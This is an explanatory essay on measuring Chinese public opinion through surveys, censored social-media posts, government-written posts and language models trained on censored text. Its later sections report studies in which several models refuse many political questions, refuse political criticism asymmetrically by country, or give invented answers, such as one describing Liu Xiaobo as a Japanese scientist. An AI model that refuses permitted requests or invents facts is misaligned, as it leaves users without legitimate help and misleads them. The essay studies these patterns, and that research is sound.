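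*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) reports milder views of AI, based on household interviews from a project led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body. Between October 2024 and February 2025, interviewers visited homes in 31 provinces and collected 10,294 valid responses. On scales from one to seven, where four is the midpoint, average ratings were 4.58 for acceptance of AI, 4.97 for its benefits and 4.50 for its risks. Acceptance ranged from 5.66 for household robots to 3.96 for virtual companions.

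Those averages exclude anyone who answered "don't know" to certain key questions, which removed about 36% of the valid responses. Many of the people excluded may still have known something about AI. Participants rated eleven uses of it, and if a different 3% had been unsure about each one, the researchers would have lost roughly a third of the sample. But nearly 90% of the remaining participants reported at least a high-school education, far more than among Chinese adults in general, so the averages for all Chinese adults could be different.

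The favourable polls could be misleading because people hid their views, because censorship and propaganda shaped the views they sincerely held, or because the samples were unrepresentative. The evidence is strongest for unrepresentative samples.

### Unrepresentative samples

Stanford HAI warns that the workplace study, which KPMG and the University of Melbourne conducted online, can overrepresent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies. It adds that differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education. The samples are therefore less likely to explain the whole gap between China and the West, but the adjustment can't account for the views of people who never join online panels. KPMG's 93% also covers only employees, so it excludes retired people and many farmers.

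In a hypothetical example, 60% of adults resemble the members of an online panel, and 85% of those adults like AI, compared with 60% of other adults. A poll of the panel would show 85% approval, ten points above the true figure of 75%, even though nobody lied.

### Hidden views

AI is a national priority in China, and official language presents adopting new technology as a duty to keep up with history. Enthusiasm is therefore the safe answer to questions about AI, but a lukewarm answer isn't necessarily dangerous. Officials are unlikely to care whether someone wants a robot vacuum cleaner, and a person answering questions about AI at work may worry more about their employer than about officials.

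The household survey is some evidence against strong pressure to praise AI. A state institution ran it, and strangers asked the questions in people's homes, where respondents might have felt obliged to give the official view. Yet their answers were only moderately positive. The international polls asked different questions, though, so comparing their results with the survey's isn't a clean test of that pressure.

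A question about AI becomes much more sensitive when it concerns the state's use or control of it. Saying whether AI saves time is safer than saying whether the police should use it to read private chats. In the Ipsos data that Stanford HAI published, China appears in charts about excitement and jobs but not in the ranking of 30 countries by trust in the government to regulate AI. The report doesn't explain the omission, so it would be wrong to assume that censorship was responsible.

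Students at two leading universities were willing to express both optimism and some concern about AI. In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at their own. *Survey*, a Jamestown Foundation article about the results, reports high optimism and strong support for regulation. The students also considered AI less likely to cause human extinction than nuclear war, pandemics, natural disasters or climate change. Their support for regulation doesn't show that they felt free to disagree with the government, because the government also supports regulating AI.

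There appears to be no published list experiment on attitudes to AI in China. Researchers there have mainly used the method to study support for the government, its leaders and their policies. In a useful first study, researchers could ask whether AI should scan private messages for rumours, both directly and as part of a list, and add a placebo list to detect counting errors. If approval were much lower on the list than in direct answers, and the placebo showed no similar gap, people would probably be hiding their opposition when asked directly. Even without a new experiment, the Academy's researchers could compare how many people answered "don't know" about household robots and about AI in public services.

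### Sincere views from filtered information

Someone may sincerely like AI after seeing hundreds of reports about its successes and hardly any about its failures. A poll that records this person as a supporter is correct about their current opinion, but it is a poor guide to what they would think after reading a wider range of news, and a list experiment can't correct for this.

*China's Last Bus* describes mass layoffs that people may not have read about. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in state enterprises, during a transition that officials presented as painful but inevitable. According to the essay, most records of their suffering have since disappeared through censorship or neglect. Younger people who know little about the layoffs may find it easier to believe that AI will create plenty of new jobs.

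But the essay argues that the memory survived as a fear of missing the "last bus", the final chance to join a change that will leave everyone else behind. A worker who takes an AI course may be excited by the technology or terrified of becoming unemployable, and in either case may tell a pollster that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The household survey gives this some support, since people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more willing to accept it. The essay makes a good case that both feelings exist, but neither source measures how many people's enthusiasm is really fear.

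An experiment could separate the effects of information from those of fear. Researchers could give a random half of participants balanced reports about AI and jobs, then ask everyone how hopeful and how worried they are. Making the reports available might not be enough, because the students in Beijing who gained free access to the uncensored internet didn't start reading sensitive news until researchers encouraged them.

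### How to read a poll from China

Carter, Carter and Schick advise scholars in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* to stop using direct questions to measure political opinions in China. That goes too far, because lists have large errors of their own and direct answers can still be informative if readers take some precautions:

- **Check how people joined the sample.** If a poll used an online panel, its results describe the sort of people who join such panels. They may not apply to villagers, older people or minorities.
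- **Put the silent people back in.** Find the share who skipped the question, then calculate the result as if they had all said yes and as if they had all said no. If the poll doesn't publish this share, treat a small majority with caution.
- **Consider who might object to the answer.** A high rating for household robots is more believable than a high rating for Xi. A question about "the internet" may cover both fraud and political posts, so check the exact wording.
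- **Give criticism more weight than praise.** People under pressure to sound loyal have little reason to invent complaints. If 40% openly criticise a policy, the true share of critics in the sample is probably at least that high.
- **Look for the opposite question.** Truex describes a survey in which 55% of people found it acceptable to unify with Taiwan by force, and 55% found it acceptable to keep things as they are. A pollster who asked only one of these questions could have reported a majority for war or a majority for leaving Taiwan alone.
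- **Be careful with differences between groups.** Before concluding that education or foreign news changes opinions, ask whether those people have more to lose by being frank, or more practice at giving the expected answer.
- **Compare a poll with earlier rounds of the same poll.** A change is more informative than a single figure if the sample and wording stayed the same. But if police began punishing critics between the two rounds, a rise in approval may only mean that more people were afraid to disapprove.

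## Posts as a measure of opinion

The posts a researcher downloads leave out many opinions people hold and include some that officials paid for. Posts still seem to avoid some of the problems of surveys, because people write them without a pollster's prompting and researchers can collect millions cheaply.

### From a view to a download

Suppose 300 people in Lin's county have an opinion about how officials handled the poisoned river. The numbers in the table are invented, except for the share of posts that filters block, which is one quarter, as in the 2013 experiment by King and colleagues.

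| Stage | Critical | Supportive | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who hold the view | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| People who write a post | 80 | 48 | 63% |
| Posts that pass the filter | 60 | 36 | 63% |
| Posts still online a day later | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Posts that appear in search results | 15 | 30 | 33% |

A researcher who searched for posts about the river the next day would conclude that a third of people were critical, when two-thirds were. Deletion and ranking caused this error because they affected critics more. The filter blocked both sides at the same rate, so it only made the subject look less important.

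Censors can delete posts within minutes. For *The Velocity of Censorship* (2013), Zhu, Phipps and colleagues checked the pages of often-censored Weibo users once a minute in 2012. Of the deletions they recorded, 5% came within 8 minutes of posting. A researcher who checked half an hour after each post appeared would have found about 70% of the posts that censors eventually removed, and one who waited a day would have found about 10%.

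King and colleagues tracked blog and forum posts about three news stories, including a 2011 subway crash in Shanghai, and found that most deletions came within 24 hours of posting and a few after more than five days.

Posts may be deleted days after they are written, so a dataset can depend on when it was collected. At 3:25 a.m. on 27 July 2012, Weibo began removing 44 posts containing the phrase "37 people", apparently a reference to the death toll from floods in Beijing. Different users had written the posts two to five days earlier, and all 44 disappeared within five minutes. Two researchers who downloaded posts about the floods, one just before the deletions and one a day later, could have reached different conclusions about how many people were discussing the deaths.

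Weibo also hid posts without deleting them. Zhu and colleagues submitted a test post containing "cgc", the initials of the activist Chen Guangcheng. It looked normal to the account that wrote it, but other accounts got an error page. Another test post, containing "falun", from the banned Falun Gong religious movement, took more than five hours to appear, although Weibo had announced a delay of one or two minutes. These tests show that hidden and delayed posts existed, but not how common they were. Low ranking is even harder to measure because anyone with the address can still open a low-ranked post. There appears to be no published estimate of how many posts Chinese platforms deliberately rank low.

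### What rapid capture can and can't fix

A program that copied each post from its author's page within a minute would find 60 critical posts and 36 supportive ones in Lin's county, or 63% critical. That figure would be close to the truth because the program would avoid nearly all the error from deletion and ranking.

That closeness is partly luck. If fear had silenced 160 of the 200 critics instead of 120, only 40 would have written and 30 would have passed the filter. The same program would then have reported that 45% were critical. No one could detect the difference from the data, because it doesn't include the posts people were afraid to write.

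Yang and Xu checked Weibo posts often enough to capture many comments before they were deleted. But they collected only the first page of comments under each post, so they may have missed comments that Weibo ranked lower.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem either. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion*, prove that even someone who has every surviving post can't recover the original proportions without knowing the deletion rates. The arithmetic is simple:

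**original posts = surviving posts ÷ (1 − share deleted)**

In Lin's county, 30 critical and 30 supportive posts survive the first day. There could have been 60 critical and 36 supportive posts originally, with censors deleting half of the critical ones and a sixth of the supportive ones. There could also have been 60 of each, with censors deleting half of each.

The proof assumes that censors delete at random within each category. In practice, they might remove complaints that name the mayor and leave those that mention only "the relevant departments", which would make critics look milder as well as fewer.

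Survivorship bias can also cause errors in the software that researchers use to sort posts. When Xia and colleagues tried to separate Weibo posts about real strikes from other posts that mentioned strikes, five standard methods missed between 67% and 100% of the real ones. The researchers argue that censorship makes such errors worse, because a program that minimises its total number of mistakes gives little weight to a category that has become rare. Versions of the same methods adapted to miss no more than 20% of real strikes missed 15% to 20%. These versions help researchers find the strike posts that survive censorship, but can't recover those that were removed.

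### Posts written for the government

Officials also add posts. People in China call the writers the "50-cent party", after a rumour that they earn half a yuan per post. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) estimated that the government produced 448 million such posts in 2013.

The estimate begins with leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province with about 470,000 people. Workers had emailed the office copies of their posts to prove that they had done their job, and the researchers recovered 43,757 of them. They then scaled up in three steps:

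1. **The district.** The emails contained 30,215 posts from one year. They also revealed 202 Weibo accounts that had ten or fewer followers and interacted with government pages. The researchers found 829 more accounts like these and assumed that the number of posts rose in proportion, which gave about 154,000.
2. **The province.** That is 0.531 posts for each internet user in the district. Applying the same rate to Jiangxi gave 10.65 million.
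3. **The country.** Dividing by the number of internet users in Jiangxi gave 0.7255 posts per user, and multiplying by China's 618 million users gave 448 million.

The rate should not have changed between the last two steps, but the second step implies about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi, while the third uses 14.7 million. Using the same number in both steps would give a national total of about 328 million. Both totals depend on one district being typical of China, and the researchers give no margin of error.

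A survey provides better evidence that the suspected accounts belonged to government commenters. Researchers who had identified some commenters from a leak sent private messages to suspected ones in other parts of China, asking whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance" or online commenting. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of the known commenters and 19% of a random group of other users. Only 6.5% of the people contacted answered, but the similarity between the first two groups would be hard to explain if most of the suspects were ordinary citizens.

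In a sample of 100 counties, 64% of the suspected commenters' posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary heroes, and only 4% argued for or against anything. The researchers had expected more arguments with critics. A search for posts about Lin's river would find few of these posts, but a program that scored the mood of everything written in the county could count a campaign of tributes as public contentment.

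King and colleagues estimated that the government wrote one in every 178 posts on commercial sites, but their own figures, 212 million out of about 80 billion, imply about one in 380. On average, either share would hardly change a national measure of mood. But the posts came in coordinated bursts, so they could outnumber real ones on a small local forum for a day. The figures are also more than a decade old, and language models have since made such posts much easier to write.

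### What officials can see

Officials who read monitoring reports have much better access to online speech than researchers do. Platforms can keep the posts they block, delete or rank low, and police can obtain private messages. In principle, the state can therefore recover every loss in the table except the first, which monitoring itself may have caused.

Propaganda can also mislead the government that pays for it. The office in Zhanggong knew which comments its workers had written, but a ministry in Beijing that counted cheerful posts from the district might not know. Analysts may add further distortion, as in the slanted briefings Anthropic described.

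There is a good case that the state still learns a lot from online posts. King and colleagues argue that leaving criticism online helps national leaders find local officials who are making people angry and replace them before a protest starts. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes wider research with the same logic, in which authoritarian governments have reasons to permit complaints that expose wrongdoing and to restrict messages that help people organise. But the Chinese experiments measured which posts survived, not whether officials read them or acted on them.

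Petitions and government hotlines may be even more useful to officials than public posts. If a resident phones the county about the smell from a chemical plant, officials learn of the complaint but the neighbours don't, so it doesn't help angry residents see how many others are angry too. Someone who would never criticise an official on Weibo may still call about a blocked drain or unpaid wages.

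Monitoring can also distort private channels for complaints. In Xu's experiment, students became less willing to complain to a ministry's mailbox after reading that their university could identify them. Local officials also have a reason to stop complaints from reaching their superiors, and the police guidance that Anthropic reported included stopping people from petitioning. Private channels probably work best for practical problems that a local office can fix without embarrassing anyone important.

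### The White Paper protests

The protests of November 2022 were named after the blank sheets of paper that people held up. They are a useful test of what monitoring reveals because they seemed sudden but followed months of visible anger about Covid-19 lockdowns.

In April, people in Shanghai shared "Voices of April", a video with recordings of residents pleading for food and medical help, and reposted it in altered forms as censors removed it. In September, 27 people died when a bus taking them to quarantine crashed in Guizhou province. In October, a protester hung banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing calling for an end to lockdowns and for Xi's removal. In mid-November, residents of Guangzhou tore down barriers, and about a week later workers at a huge iPhone factory in Zhengzhou clashed with police.

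On 24 November, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people. Many believed that lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue or trapped the victims, but officials denied this. Within three days, crowds had gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities.

How much of this was visible beforehand depended on who was looking:

- **Ordinary users** could see parts of it before censors removed them. They could tell that other people were angry, but not how many or whether those people would join a protest.
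- **Outside researchers** could study the posts that archives or rapid capture had saved, along with videos that people sent abroad. They couldn't see most private chats, and a dataset collected a day late would have missed much of the anger.
- **Officials** had access to deleted posts, hotline calls and police reports. The clashes in Guangzhou and Zhengzhou had also shown them that some people were willing to act.

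The national government had already shortened quarantine and eased some other rules on 11 November, almost two weeks before the fire. This suggests leaders knew the policy had become a problem, though economic damage could have convinced them of this without any information about public opinion.

The protests therefore suggest that knowing about discontent isn't enough to predict a protest. They are only weak evidence that officials were unaware of the discontent. In Kuran's example, officials who knew all ten private opinions would still have been surprised when nine people began to object. People in Shanghai may not have known they would join a crowd until they saw one.

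Complaints may also have revealed more about how local officials carried out the policy than about the policy itself. A resident who called a hotline for food told the city that deliveries had failed, but had good reason not to add that the national policy, which Xi had publicly defended, should end. Local officials could safely pass on complaints about deliveries but had less reason to pass on criticism of the policy. The briefings leaders read that autumn aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the leaders underestimated the opposition or understood it and considered the virus the greater danger.

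### Learning from censored text

If posts are unreliable and surveys are difficult, a researcher might ask a language model to answer questions as a Chinese citizen would. The prompt could describe a teacher in a county town who has 200 followers and lives near a polluted river. A model can simulate thousands of such respondents in an hour without putting anyone at risk from the police. But the model learned how people in China talk from text that censors and propaganda offices had already shaped.

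In 2021, Yang and Roberts measured one effect of this by comparing software trained on Baidu Baike with software trained on the Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu's encyclopedia requires editors to register their real names, and it reviews every change before publication. Entries on subjects such as national leaders may cite only government media. When the researchers tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the 1989 protests in Beijing, the site returned an error.

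The software represented each word as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. This let the researchers check whether a word such as "democracy" was closer to words like "stability" or words like "chaos". They repeated the check with a general dictionary of positive and negative words. In the table, a negative number means that the Baidu version was less favourable than the Wikipedia version. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

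| Subject | Stability and prosperity, or chaos and decline | Positive or negative words in general |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Surveillance | +0.09 | +0.73 |
| The Communist Party | +1.05 | +1.39 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | +0.50 |

Chance could explain the two differences smaller than 0.1. The last row is inconsistent, perhaps because Baidu Baike contains so little about dissidents that the software had few sentences to learn from. Censorship can make a model's associations with a person unclear as well as negative.

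The researchers then used both versions, with the same labelled training headlines, to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative. With the best method, the Baidu version was right 83% of the time and the Wikipedia version 82%, but these similar scores hid different mistakes. The Baidu version tended to rate headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively. With a simpler method, it labelled as negative a headline in which Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does.

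Yang and Roberts can't separate the effects of censorship from those of other differences between the two encyclopedias. Wikipedia's editors are also not typical of people in China, since most people there can't easily reach the site.

Modern models learn from far more text, but Waight and colleagues found that some of it repeats official wording. They searched 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. About 3.1 million, or 1.64%, shared long passages with articles scripted by the Party's propaganda department or published on an official app for studying Xi's ideas. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove most of this material by blocking official sources.

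The researchers gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect.

Commercial models gave different answers in different languages. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time for questions about China's politics and about 50% of the time for other questions. The team found similar gaps in larger models and repeated the comparison with the newest ones when the study came out in 2026.

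When a language model simulates a survey respondent, the opinion it gives may depend on the language of the prompt. The answer more favourable to the government isn't necessarily less accurate, because many people in China sincerely support the government and the training data includes their writing too.

### When a model refuses to answer

Developers also restrict what a trained model will say. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked 145 political questions of nine models released between 2023 and early 2025. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions. DeepSeek refused about 36%. None of the American models refused more than 3%.

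Some Chinese models gave false answers instead of refusing. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, versus 6% to 10% for the American models whose answers the researchers could compare. In a simulated survey, a false answer is worse than a refusal because a researcher can count refusals but may not notice an invented fact.

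Training text alone probably doesn't explain the refusals. Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu think companies were following government rules, though their comparison can't prove it.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models with requests that differed only in the country named. Chinese models were more likely to refuse a political request when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They were especially likely to refuse help with organising people, even in support of the government, a pattern that resembles the deletions in 2011 and 2013. But they also refused some requests for criticism unrelated to organising. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company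 risks punishment for a forbidden answer and, unlike the state, gains nothing from hearing complaints. A respondent simulated with a Chinese model may therefore express less criticism than a real person could on Weibo.

Choosing an American model doesn't always avoid this. *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a test of ten commercial models by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about five countries that restrict speech, including China, and 14% of those about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for protest flyers about Xi but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so a researcher's choice of model could determine whether a simulated critic says anything.

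### What a simulated respondent would inherit

A model playing Lin would draw on complaints that people dared to write and censors left online. It could not have learned from the three angry sentences Lin deleted, but it might have learned from official articles copied onto ordinary websites and from cheerful comments written by propaganda workers. The developer's restrictions might then block or change its answer.

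Models also learn from foreign news and from Chinese speakers abroad, who may be more critical of the government than people in Lin's county. A simulated respondent could therefore sound too loyal on one question and too hostile on another, and asking a million copies would not cancel out the errors.

Researchers can reduce some of these problems by comparing several models, asking in more than one language and counting refusals. They also need to check the models' answers against those of real people, but agreement with a published survey would be weak evidence. A model that gives a figure of over 90% for trust in the national government may be repeating a survey result from its training data, along with any exaggeration in it. Correctly predicting the results of a new list experiment before they were published would be stronger evidence.
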